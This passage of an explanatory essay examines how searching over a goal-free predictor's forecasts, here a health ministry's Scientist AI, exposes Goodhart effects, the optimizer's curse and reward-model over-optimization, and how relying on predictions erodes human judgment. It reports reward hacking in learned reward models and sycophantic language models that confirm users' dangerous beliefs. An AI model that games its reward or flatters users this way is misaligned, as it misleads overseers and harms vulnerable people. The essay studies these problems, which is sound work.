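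In the regressional form, the measure equals the goal plus random noise, so a plan can score well because it is good or because the noise raised its score. Suppose two plans would each prevent 500 admissions, but the predictor estimates 600 for one and 400 for the other. The program keeps the plan rated at 600, which prevents 100 fewer admissions than the ministry expected. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this form unavoidable with any inexact measure.

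The extremal form occurs when the search selects plans unlike those used to learn the relationship. Suppose hospital stays in the ministry's records last four to eight days, and hospitals with shorter stays have more free beds and healthier patients. A search for the plan that frees the most beds might then select one that sends every patient home after one day. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two causes. The measure may rely on a simplified relationship that was only roughly right even in the familiar range, or the actual relationship may change beyond some point.

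The causal form occurs when a plan relies on a correlation that the plan itself breaks. Suppose districts with many early bookings have fewer admissions because well-run clinics both fill their appointment books and treat patients promptly. A plan that books everyone automatically would raise the number of bookings without improving any clinic. The program can avoid this mistake by having the predictor estimate what would happen if the ministry made the bookings, instead of what usually happens in districts with many early bookings. The accuracy of that estimate depends on the predictor's causal model.

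In the adversarial form, someone with other aims exploits the predictor's errors. Suppose contractors may submit plans, and one of them has a copy of the predictor. In a model from Manheim and Garrabrant, that contractor would submit plans for which its profit multiplied by the predictor's error is large. These are profitable plans that the predictor overrates and loss-making plans that it underrates. The ministry's program discards the underrated plans, so its search leaves mainly those that are profitable for the contractor. MIRI adds that this can happen without an outsider, because a large enough space of plans is bound to contain some that amount to adversarial strategies.

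MIRI also expects the forms to appear in roughly this order as the search gets stronger: regressional, causal, extremal and adversarial. A ministry that has learned to correct its scores after searching 10 plans may therefore run into new kinds of failure when it searches 10,000.

### The optimizer's curse

Decision analysts call the regressional form the optimizer's curse. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gave it that name and showed that people who choose the option with the highest estimated value should expect to be disappointed, even if every estimate is unbiased.

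Let the true values of the 1,000 plans follow a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Let the predictor's errors follow the same distribution, independently of the values. The scores then have a variance of 1 + 1 = 2 and a standard deviation of about 1.41. The largest of 1,000 independent draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 3.24, so the best score averages

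3.24 × 1.41 ≈ 4.6.

Half of the variance in the scores comes from errors, so on average half of a high score is error too. The plan that scores 4.6 is worth about 2.3.

The disappointment grows with the number of options. The forum post *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It* quotes a textbook example in which every option is worth exactly zero. With 3 options, the highest estimate exceeds the true value by about 0.85 standard deviations of the error, and with 30 options by about 2.

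Real differences between the options reduce the disappointment, but less than Smith and Winkler first reported. Their *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) fixes a mistake in their simulation of three options. When the true values are one standard deviation of the estimation error apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54, compared with 0.22 in the original paper. The decision maker picks the best option 73 percent of the time in this case, so officials can choose well and still promise the public too much.

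In a blog post, *The optimizer's curse* (2026), the statistician Andrew Gelman stresses that a naive estimate of the chosen option's value will be too high, but that this doesn't mean the optimizer decides badly.

The remedy from Smith and Winkler is to combine each score with a prior by Bayes' rule before choosing:

expected true value = score × (variance of true values) / (variance of true values + variance of errors).

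Here the fraction is 1/2, so a score of 4.6 becomes an estimate of 2.3, which is what the plan is worth on average. Selection cannot bias this estimate, because the estimate already accounts for all the scores that the selection depends on. A predictor that returned the exact posterior would have estimated 2.3 from the start.

When all errors have the same variance, this correction leaves the ranking unchanged, so the ministry still adopts the same plan, although the best of the 1,000 would have been worth 3.24. The correction can change the choice if the predictor's errors vary more for some plans than for others. Suppose a familiar plan scores 3 with an error variance of 0.25, and a novel plan scores 4 with an error variance of 3. The corrected estimates are 3 / 1.25 = 2.4 for the familiar plan and 4 / 4 = 1 for the novel one.

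The correction's accuracy depends on the prior. If the prior gave true values a variance of 3 when the actual variance was 1, the predictor would multiply the score by 3/4 instead of 1/2, and would predict about 3.4 for a plan worth 2.3.

### A perfect forecast of the wrong quantity

Now suppose the predictor makes no errors at all. It knows exactly how many admissions each plan would prevent, but the officials also care about postponed operations, village clinics and much else that nobody put into the question. Let *M* be the measure they asked about and *W* what they want, both standard normal, with a correlation of 0.8. If the two are jointly normal, then

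*W* = 0.8 *M* + 0.6 *Z*,

where *Z* is an independent standard normal variable that stands for everything the question left out. The best of 1,000 plans has a measure of about 3.2, and its expected worth is 0.8 × 3.24 ≈ 2.6.

This gap differs from the optimizer's curse because the score of 3.2 is correct, and the plan will prevent exactly as many admissions as predicted. More data, a better prior or a larger computer cannot raise the 2.6, since the predictor already predicts *M* perfectly. To raise it, the officials would have to ask about something closer to *W*, which is hard to do, as the previous section described.

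A larger search widens the gap between the chosen plan's measure and its worth. With a million plans, the highest measure averages about 4.9 and that plan is worth about 3.9, so the gap grows from about 0.6 to 1.0. The plan's worth still rises, and under joint normality it always would, so an official could search without limit and never do harm.

But a correlation across all plans can stay high even when the measure fails for the most extreme ones. Suppose the formula for *W* holds up to a measure of 3, and every plan above that is worth −5 because it reaches its figures by emptying wards of patients who still need care. Only 1.35 plans in 1,000 lie above 3, so the correlation falls only from 0.80 to 0.76. An official who inspected 100 plans at random would have an 87 percent chance of seeing none of the bad ones. The plan with the highest measure would be worth about 1.1 on average in a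 search of 10 plans and about 1.0 in a search of 100. In a search of 1,000, it would be worth about −3.1, because its measure would be above 3 nearly three times in four.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the effect of pushing a measure further depends on how often it differs from the goal by a very large amount. They call Goodhart's law weak when pushing the measure further is merely useless, and strong when it harms the goal. The strong form is more likely when the discrepancies are long-tailed, meaning that very large gaps are rare but not negligible. The ministry would therefore need to know how its measure differs from its goal among extreme plans, about which it has the fewest records.

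### Why the search finds the predictor's rare mistakes

A predictor can be almost always right and still mislead anyone who keeps only its highest scores. Suppose it scores 999 of 1,000 plans exactly and overrates the other by 5 standard deviations. A check of randomly chosen answers would put its accuracy at 99.9 percent. But the overrated plan scores about 5 on average, while the best of the others scores about 3.2. A program that picks the highest score will therefore choose the overrated plan about 95 percent of the time, even though that plan is on average hardly better than one drawn at random.

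The accuracy guarantee for Scientist AI covers typical queries, so it offers little assurance to someone who searches for highly rated plans. The officials make 1,000 typical queries but act on only one answer, which they choose because it is extreme. Bengio and colleagues describe quick neural-network predictions as potentially incoherent and brittle on unfamiliar inputs, though they expect the Explainer's slower reasoning to help. Consequence-invariant training doesn't address this problem because it restricts how developers select predictors, not how the officials select plans.

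The search also makes people more likely to choose a harmful plan that the guardrail missed. In the previous section's example, the guardrail let through 5 harmful plans among 9,905. Suppose those five tend to score two standard deviations higher than the rest because they save money on safety checks. The top-scoring plan will be harmful about one time in six, compared with about one in 2,000 for a plan picked at random.

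A study of refugee placement gives some idea of how large these errors can be. Governments have used predictive models to assign refugees to cities where they are likely to find work. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, simulated a version of this problem in which no assignment could do better than chance. They then applied a published method that uses models both to choose an assignment and to estimate its benefit. The estimated employment gains were around 60 percent, though the true gain was zero. Published estimates for real refugees range from 22 to 75 percent.

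Bastani and colleagues also examined the usual defences of this method: that the model is accurate and calibrated, that the historical assignments were random, that the model is flexible enough to fit the truth, or that researchers used separate data to choose a policy and to evaluate it. The paper constructs an example in which all of these hold and the reported gain is still arbitrarily far from the truth, because a model's errors can be small across the recorded cases but large in the cases that a new policy makes common. Of 55 recent papers in the journal *Management Science* that reported such gains, all but two relied on this kind of evaluation.

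These results concern ordinary statistical models. The exact posterior would not predict gains that its prior and data gave no reason to expect, but a trained predictor only approximates that posterior, and the posterior itself depends on its prior. MIRI asks whether a prior can be trusted to account for problems in proposals that someone has optimized to score well under that same prior. It notes that human judgment certainly could not be trusted in that position.

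### Measured over-optimization

Researchers have measured this effect most carefully in reward models, which learn from examples to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Like the predictor, a reward model gives a score and has no goals. Developers use it to pick the best of many answers from a language model, much as the ministry uses the predictor to pick a plan.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) ran the standard experiment in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human judgments would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters to define the true score. They trained smaller models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its judgments to serve as imperfect measures of that score. Then they selected answers by the smaller models' scores and recorded each one's true score.

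The true score rose at first and later fell, while the small models' scores continued to rise. For the best of *n* answers, the true score *R* followed the formula

R = d × (α − β × d), where d² = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

Here *d* measures how strongly the search selects, and α and β depend on the reward model. With invented values of 1 for α and 0.25 for β, the true score peaks at 1.0 when the search covers about 150 answers, then falls to 0.95 with 1,000 answers and 0.66 with 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using searches of up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results when they tested it on searches of up to 60,000.

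Gao and colleagues attributed the α term partly to regressional error and the decline mostly to the extremal form. If the only error were well-behaved noise, the true score could never fall as the measured score rose. Larger reward models and more training data improved the results, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons hardly did better than chance. Gao and colleagues thought the language models of 2022 were too weak to manipulate a score on purpose, and warned that the pattern might no longer hold once models could. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found a similar pattern in methods that train a language model on preferences without a separate reward model.

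The 2022 experiments did not yield a clean rule for how much additional data helps. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They treated the scores of a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the true scores and trained smaller models, with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each of 128 new prompts, they generated 8,192 answers and used the small models to choose among different numbers of them, up to the full set. They then recorded the highest average true score achieved with any number of answers.

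This peak grew roughly with √(ln *M*), where *M* is the number of comparisons. For the smallest model and noise-free comparisons, this formula explained 99.2 percent of the variation in the peak, compared with 57 percent for a straight line in *M*. Plain ln *M* explained 99.0 percent, so the data could not distinguish between the two logarithmic formulas for that model, but both mean very slow growth. If the gain were exactly proportional to √(ln *M*), increasing the data 500-fold, from 600 comparisons to 300,000, would raise it by only 40 percent. Doubling the gain from 600 comparisons would take about 130 billion comparisons.

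Aouad and colleagues also prove an upper limit in a simplified model with normally distributed true scores. The expected gain from selection is at most

σ × √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}),

where σ is the standard deviation of true scores, *K* measures how far the search departs from an uninformed choice, and *p* is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given question. For a search through *n* answers, *K* is at most about ln *n* − 1. The smaller of the two terms sets the limit, so a search can usefully grow only as far as the data support it. Suppose the ministry had 10,000 comparisons and *p* were one tenth. The two terms would be equal at about 5,400 plans, and a larger search could not raise the limit, though it could still expose more of the predictor's errors.

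In all these experiments, a model stood in for human judgment, so they measure the gap between a learned score and the judgments it learned from, but not the gap between those judgments and what people want. The peaks also show the search at its best, because the researchers could see the true score and note where it was highest. The ministry sees only the predictor's score, which may keep rising long after the plans have begun to get worse.

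### Choosing at random among good plans

One remedy is to search less hard. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed a way to do this called quantilization. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced her work, gives the example of a system that has to make money on the stock market, whether or not it causes a crash.

A quantilizer starts from a trusted distribution of plans, such as those that experienced planners would propose. It ranks these plans by score, keeps the top fraction *f*, and picks one at random. Suppose the scores of plans in the trusted distribution exceed their true values by at most *c* on average. In the worst case, all of the overestimation falls within the top fraction, so the average overestimate there is at most *c* / *f*.

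If the predictor overestimates the planners' proposals by at most 2 prevented deaths on average, a random plan from the top tenth is overestimated by at most 2 / 0.1 = 20 in expectation. For the top hundredth the bound is 200, and for the top thousandth it is 2,000. An official who could accept an expected overestimate of 40 would set *f* to 2 / 40, or 5 percent.

The table applies the method to the plans described above, whose measure correlates at about 0.8 with what people want. The last column gives the average worth if every plan with a measure above 3 is worth −5.

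| How the ministry chooses | Average measure | Average worth under joint normality | Average worth if plans above 3 fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random from the top 10 percent | 1.8 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| At random from the top 1 percent | 2.7 | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| At random from the top 0.1 percent | 3.4 | 2.7 | −5.0 |
| The best of 1,000 | 3.2 | 2.6 | −3.1 |

By choosing from the top tenth, the ministry gives up about half of the benefit if the measure holds up, but avoids disaster if it does not. The table also shows a weakness that MIRI points out. Someone who lowers *f* sees the measured results improve at every step, until the plans suddenly fail.

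MIRI also asks where the trusted distribution comes from and how anyone would estimate *c*. Past proposals could supply the distribution, but a ministry facing a new disease may have none that apply. The predictor could estimate what experienced planners would propose, but the officials would then be trusting it for the distribution as well as the scores. People can also undo the method without changing its code. A minister who dislikes the plan she is given and keeps asking for another draw until one scores very high is again searching for plans the predictor rates well.

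### Narrow answers and several questions

Another approach limits how much information the machine can output. Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke proposed a low-bandwidth oracle in their 2017 paper *Good and Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, which could pick, for example, from a short list of answers that people have written. A choice among 8 answers carries 3 bits, which leaves much less room for manipulation than a page of text.

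Armstrong and O'Rorke worried about an oracle that wants to influence its readers. A predictor without goals has no such motive, and a probability is already a narrow answer. Limiting a predictor to narrow answers also does little against the errors that a search exploits, because a single "yes" is enough to recommend an overrated plan.

Coarse answers can still weaken the search. If the scaffold reports only whether a plan falls in the top tenth, the officials can't tell which plan scores highest, and have to choose among about 100 candidates at random or on other grounds. If the set of plans is trusted, choosing at random amounts to quantilization. But the officials could recover the ranking by asking whether each plan is in the top twentieth, then the top fortieth, and so on, so the limit must apply to the whole series of questions.

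Averaging the predictor's answers to several wordings of the same question reduces errors that depend on the wording. If half of the error variance in the earlier example comes from the wording and the other half affects every version of the question, averaging over four versions cuts the error variance from 1 to 0.5 + 0.5 / 4 = 0.625. The plan chosen from 1,000 is then worth about 2.5 instead of 2.3. Unlimited rewording would raise this only to 2.6, because the shared errors remain, while error-free scores would give 3.2. A plan whose score changes greatly with the wording is also worth checking more closely.

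Experiments on reward models support the same conclusion. Aouad and colleagues report that combining several models can reduce over-optimization, and according to the title of one study they cite, such ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

When a question leaves something out, rewording it cannot help, but asking about a different quantity can. Suppose the officials score plans by admissions prevented and also by predicted patient survey results. If each measure has a correlation of 0.8 with what the officials want, and their errors are unrelated, the average of the two has a correlation of about 0.88. The top-scoring plan out of 1,000 is then worth about 2.9 standard deviations more than the average plan, instead of 2.6. If both measures leave out the village clinics, adding the second helps less.

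### Testing the winner

The officials can also stop relying on the predictor once it has produced a short list. A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* recommends examining the highest-rated options hardest, to try to show that they are not as good as they look. The ministry could try its ten best plans in randomly chosen districts and count the admissions. Bastani and colleagues prefer such evaluations, which use observed outcomes instead of outcomes that a model has filled in. If earlier assignments were random, the ministry could also use old records, looking only at cases where the new plan would have made the same choice. But with 1,000 equally likely choices, only about one record in 1,000 would match.

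Choosing the winner of the trial brings back a smaller version of the curse. Mudd et al. (2025) study companies that use the same online experiments to select changes and to estimate their effects. The estimates are too high, and the bias grows with noisier experiments and stricter selection. They propose a Bayesian correction that adjusts each experiment separately, which makes the results less sensitive to the choice of prior.

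The ministry can't run a trial of a plan that might cause an epidemic. And a plan that keeps admissions low by turning sick people away would pass a trial that counts only admissions.

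## How relying on predictions changes human judgment

An official who knew the hospitals well might catch such a plan before any trial began. She would ask why admissions were so low in a month when the wards are usually full, and where the patients had gone. Most of the safeguards described so far depend on people like her to notice the predictor's errors, remember the village clinics and set the thresholds. But working with the predictor every day may change how well she judges.

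### Following wrong advice

People can misuse a machine's advice by accepting it despite evidence against it (over-reliance, or automation bias) or by rejecting it when it is good (under-reliance). *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* notes that over-reliance also leads people to overlook things the machine doesn't flag. For instance, an official might miss a new influenza strain because no forecast included it.

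The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, who asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms. The radiologists saw suggested ratings they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80 percent of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20 percent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82 and 46 percent.

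Ten correct suggestions in a row are weak evidence of reliability. A system that is wrong 10 percent of the time would get all ten right about 35 percent of the time, and one that is wrong 30 percent of the time would do so about 3 percent of the time. The radiologists had little reason to expect so many errors, so the experiment probably shows more over-reliance than hospitals would see with a better system.

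Training physicians to use AI doesn't remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomized trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour AI course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each physician diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. These physicians scored 14 percentage points lower on diagnostic reasoning than the other half (95 percent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the errors didn't affect their scores on the other three cases, they scored about 28 points lower on average on the cases with flawed recommendations.

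All the physicians in the comparison group had access to sound recommendations, so the 14-point difference combines the harm from bad advice with the loss of good advice. The trial therefore can't show whether the physicians would have done better without AI.

*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a radiography study, measured people's accuracy before and after they saw an AI system's verdict and a heatmap of the areas that influenced it. Accuracy rose by 13.4 points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 when it was wrong. Among students, it rose by 13.0 points when the AI was right and fell by 9.6 when it was wrong. Assuming these effects stayed the same at every error rate, the feedback would lower students' overall accuracy only if the AI were wrong more than about 58 percent of the time. People can therefore follow many wrong answers and still benefit on average, but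 that average is less reassuring when a single wrong answer could allow an epidemic to spread.

### Judges who keep the decision

Like the ministry, bail judges receive a forecast and still make the decision. Dozens of American jurisdictions give them the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which uses a defendant's age and criminal record to score the risk that he will miss a court date or commit a new crime. A separate formula, which reflects local circumstances and values, turns the scores into a recommendation about release and bail.

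*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analyses a randomized trial of the PSA covering 1,891 cases in Dane County, Wisconsin. The judge saw the assessment in about half the cases. Decisions matched its recommendation in 75.5 percent of those cases and 69.9 percent of the rest, but the rate of wrong decisions did not change. Always following the recommendation would have worked less well than leaving decisions to the judge, mainly because it would have imposed cash bail on more people who would have committed no crime.

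Wrong decisions are hard to count because nobody sees how a defendant who had to post bail would have behaved without it. But researchers can compare two groups if they randomly assign which cases come with an assessment. Suppose each group has 1,000 defendants. Without the assessment, the judge releases 600 people who stay out of trouble and 150 who offend. With it, the judge releases 620 who stay out of trouble and 160 who offend. Both groups should contain about the same number of people who would stay out of trouble if released, so the judge must have imposed unnecessary bail on about 20 fewer people in the second group. The judge also released 10 more people who offended, so the assessment reduced wrong decisions by about 10 overall, although nobody knows the total in either group.

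In *Triage Score*, Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026) report a larger effect on decisions in a randomized trial of 9,855 cases in Utah. Judges imposed cash bail where the PSA recommended release in 52.7 percent of all cases when they did not see it and 46.1 percent when they did. Of the people the PSA would have released, judges released about 20 percent without seeing its recommendation and about 28 percent after seeing it.

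Whether the Utah judges decided better with the PSA depends on one's values. Imai and colleagues found that the more harm one attributes to cash bail itself, the more often the decisions made with the PSA are better. They also criticise risk scores for predicting only what happens without an intervention. Two defendants may each have a 40 percent risk if released without bail, but bail might reduce one's risk to 10 percent and leave the other's unchanged. The ministry's predictor avoids this flaw because it gives a forecast for each option.

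*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviewed the research on risk scores in court and found at most modest effects on decisions. Judges often overrode the recommendations, and the review found no sign of over-reliance. In one Virginia study, the recommendations' influence declined over time. These findings count against the fear that people inevitably come to follow a machine without thinking, although most of the evidence comes from a few simple instruments in American courts.

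But overriding a forecast can be a mistake too. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that 90 percent of the bail judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Most of these judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10 percent beat the algorithm on accuracy and fairness. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the better judges were less likely to release people accused of violence against an adult, while the weaker ones put too much weight on facts such as an out-of-state address.

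In Dane County, by contrast, the judge did better than the algorithm. The two studies examined different courts, so both may be right. To tell whether its officials rely on the predictor too much or too little, a ministry has to find out who was right when they disagreed with it, not just how often they disagreed.

Judges also respond to a recommendation for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright compared bail judges' decisions with and without an explicit recommendation. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent in marginal cases. McKay (2025) points out in *Who decides?* that adding recommendations changed decisions even when the predictions stayed the same. Albright suggests that recommendations reduce judges' liability for mistakes.

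Elections have a similar effect. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges seeking re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. They soon returned to their usual practice, and pretrial misconduct rates hardly changed.

The Scientist AI predictor only returns probabilities, so it protects officials from blame less than a recommendation would. But if the ministry's scaffold turns a 31 percent risk into the words "start in October", an official who chooses December will have to explain why she ignored that advice. She may choose October to avoid blame, even if she thinks December is better.

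### Knowing when to trust the machine

Relying on a predictor well means following it when it is right and resisting it when it is wrong. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, looked for signs of this ability in 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (95 percent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

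The outcome depended on who was better at the task. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, adding a person reduced its performance by 0.54. In one experiment, for example, the same kind of AI support helped people with two different tasks:

| Task | AI alone | Person alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
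| Classifying pictures of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI. Someone who delegates to a more capable predictor is in the same position as the people who read hotel reviews. If the officials corrected the predictor's forecasts, the results would be better than the officials' own forecasts, though worse than the predictor's. But these experiments measured only how well people did a defined task, so they don't show that an official adds nothing when she judges how much the village clinics matter.

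Explaining a forecast may not help people decide when to trust it. Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant difference between experiments with and without explanations. In a randomized study by Jabbour and colleagues, described in *AI Consilium* (2026), systematically biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not eliminate the effect.

Explanations can make errors more convincing. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 physicians 16 questions each about skin diseases. They first answered alone. They then saw an AI system's answer with its sources, judged whether the sources supported that answer, and could revise their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent.

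Sources that seemed to support the AI's answer helped physicians when that answer was right and hurt them when it was wrong. When a physician was wrong and the AI was right, the physician adopted the AI's answer 77 percent of the time if at least one source seemed to support it and 34 percent of the time otherwise. When the physician was right and the AI was wrong, the physician kept the correct answer in 23 of 25 cases if no source seemed to support the AI, but in only 8 of 23 cases if at least one did.

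The physicians had good reason to trust the sources, because the AI was right on 92.9 percent of the questions where most physicians thought the sources supported its answer, compared with 65.8 percent of the others. An official who learns that well-explained forecasts usually come true will also trust them more, and so will be least suspicious of a wrong forecast when it is well explained. But the study did not assign supporting sources at random, and some physicians may have seen support in a source because they already doubted their own answer. The study also had few cases in which the AI's advice was wrong.

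The physicians had to commit to an answer before they saw the AI's, and many still abandoned correct answers. A second look therefore offers limited protection if it only means rereading the AI's answer. *AI Consilium* also describes a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which AI gave either a first or a second opinion. Both arrangements improved diagnoses compared with conventional resources, but working with AI was not clearly better than leaving the diagnosis to it.

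Warnings about particular answers look more promising. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomized trial in which 72 physicians with AI training diagnosed six cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, a score with a green, yellow or red light. They scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95 percent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

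This seems to conflict with Vaccaro and colleagues' finding that showing an AI system's confidence made no significant difference, but the lights came from the ratings of three language models from different families, so they gave the physicians information that the original recommendation lacked. A system with no information about a new influenza strain may report as much confidence in its forecast as it would in an ordinary year. A warning from a separate source can help only if that source doesn't make the same mistake, so three predictors trained on the same hospital records would be less useful than one doctor who had seen the new strain.

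### Losing the skill to check

Relying on a machine can also make people worse at working without it. *Guiding Policymakers Toward Better AI Ethics Integration in Healthcare Regulation* cites a 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* of doctors at four Polish centres who look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. The study compared 1,443 examinations done without AI, some from before the doctors began to use AI and some from after they had used it regularly. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of the earlier examinations and 22.4 percent of the later ones.

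The study was observational and had no comparison group that never used AI, so differences between patients or a heavier workload may explain part of the decline. The decline also has to be weighed against what doctors gain when they use AI. If they found adenomas in 30 percent of examinations with AI (an invented figure), their overall detection rate would fall below its earlier level only if they did more than about 21 percent of examinations without it.

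That calculation treats AI as a tool that either works or doesn't. But an official who reviews forecasts needs her own skill most when the predictor is running and its forecasts are wrong. In the earlier ambulance example, officials caught 80 of the predictor's 100 errors. Suppose the share they catch falls by a tenth each year because they get less practice at forming their own view. After five years, they catch only 47 of the 100 errors and miss 53. Even if the predictor has improved and makes only 50 errors, they miss about 26, more than the 20 they missed originally.

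A better predictor also gives officials fewer errors to practise on. If they rarely find anything wrong, careful review will seem like a waste of time, and the ministry may accept the loss of skill for the sake of progress. It may be right to do so for tasks that people no longer need to check. But officials who stop assigning ambulances may forget why a drive that looks short on a map can take an hour in winter. They need to know this to write a sensible harm event.

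### Flattery and usefulness

Some forms of dependence arise because developers train language models on people's approval, which can make the models sycophantic, so that they tell users what they want to hear. Bengio and colleagues warn that such models may confirm vulnerable people's dangerous beliefs or plans, citing a 2026 study by Myra Cheng and colleagues. In the study's experiments, people who discussed a personal conflict with a sycophantic model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make amends. They also trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again.

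The Scientist AI design removes the training signal that rewards flattery, so the predictor isn't trained to tell an official that her plan is brilliant. But users can still select for pleasing forecasts, even if no developer trained for them. For example, a minister might consult three predictors and renew the contract of the one whose forecasts suit him best. The rules for consequence-invariant training don't prevent this because they restrict what developers do, not which predictor a customer chooses.

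Other effects depend only on the predictor being useful. The table separates them from the effects of training for approval.

| Effect on people | Does it require a system trained to please? | Can an honest predictor cause it? |
|---|---|---|
| Flattery makes them surer of their own opinion | Yes | No, but they can choose questions or predictors that suit them |
| They accept a wrong answer | No | Yes, whenever it errs |
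| They follow a recommendation to avoid blame | No | Yes, if the scaffold turns forecasts into recommendations |
| They lose skill through lack of practice | No | Yes, and a better predictor leaves them less to practise on |
| They make the same mistakes as one another | No | Yes, if many people use the same predictor |
| They come back for more advice | No, but pleasing them makes it more likely | Yes, because it saves them work |

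The experiments with physicians used language models that developers had trained partly on people's approval. *Augmentation or erosion?* suggests that such models may increase automation bias because their fluent, assured language makes answers sound more certain than they are, but notes that the studies it reviewed did not test this directly. A bare probability may therefore mislead people less. But the radiologists in the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues followed wrong ratings even though nothing had flattered or persuaded them.

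### When everyone consults the same predictor

Advice can make each person more accurate while making the group less accurate. Suppose 100 forecasters estimate the number of hospital admissions, and each one's error has a variance of 1. If their errors are independent, the average of their estimates has an error variance of 1/100, because the errors largely cancel.

Now suppose that all of them consult a predictor whose error has a variance of 0.25, and each moves halfway from their own estimate to the predictor's. An individual's error variance falls to

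(1/2)² × 1 + (1/2)² × 0.25 ≈ 0.31,

so everyone has good reason to be pleased. But the predictor's error is the same for all of them and doesn't cancel out. The average of the 100 estimates now has an error variance of

0.25 / 100 + 0.0625 = 0.065,

which is more than six times as large as before. Under these assumptions, any group of more than 12 forecasters loses accuracy in this way.

The ministry can avoid the loss by collecting the forecasters' estimates before showing them the predictor's. If it then weights the predictor's estimate by its accuracy, the error variance falls slightly, to about 0.0096. Real forecasters read the same newspapers, so their errors are never fully independent and the predictor would do less damage than in this example. But if 90 of them expect a bad winter after reading the predictor's forecast, the minister has still learned little more than that forecast,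 and she may mistake it for the view of 90 experts.

### The future self as a successor

An official who relies on the predictor this year affects how well she will judge its answers next year. She chooses which skills to practise and which to let lapse, and this shapes the person who will hold her job and decide whether to keep using the predictor. Demski and Garrabrant described the same division of power between an agent and its successor.

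An official who relies on a predictor still faces the problem of keeping her own goals the same over time, even though the predictor has no goals of its own to preserve. This problem is a form of robust delegation, and MIRI sees no deep difference between it and the problem of building a successor that shares one's goals.

An agent normally worries about a successor more capable than itself. In this case, next year's official will be more capable than today's with the predictor's help, but may be less capable without it. Today's official can't foresee her successor's decisions in detail because they will depend on forecasts that don't exist yet. She has to trust that her successor will still notice when those forecasts are wrong, and she can't assume that another year of experience will make this more likely.

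Her interests may also conflict with her successor's. Suppose the ministry can preserve the officials' skill by having them assign 100 of each year's 1,000 ambulances without the predictor. They get 15 of these wrong. The predictor gets 90 of the other 900 wrong, and the officials catch 80 percent of those errors, so 18 remain, for a total of 33 errors a year. If the officials rely on the predictor for every ambulance, only 20 errors remain in the first year, but the number grows because the officials catch a tenth fewer each year.

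| Years in office | Total errors with unaided practice | Total errors with full reliance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33 | 20 |
| 2 | 66 | 48 |
| 3 | 99 | 83 |
| 4 | 132 | 125 |
| 5 | 165 | 172 |

A minister who expects to leave after four years will do better by relying on the predictor for every ambulance. His successor will inherit officials who miss about half of the predictor's errors. Bringing back unaided practice would then do even more harm at first, because the officials have become worse at it. Each minister may leave that change to the next, much like the agents in the procrastination paradox.

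### How values shift without a manipulator

The successor may also want different things. An agent that has to satisfy people may have a reason to change what they want, as in the earlier example of the drug. A predictor that nobody has trained to reach a goal has no such reason, but people's values can still change as a side effect of using it.

One way that relying on predictions can change people's judgment is by changing what they pay attention to. The official discussed earlier set her threshold for opening the reserve ward at a 0.2 probability of a bed shortage, because she considered a shortage four times as bad as moving the village nurses unnecessarily. Each week she receives a prediction of how many city patients might lack a bed. Nobody requests predictions about the villagers, so she hears about them only in an occasional letter.

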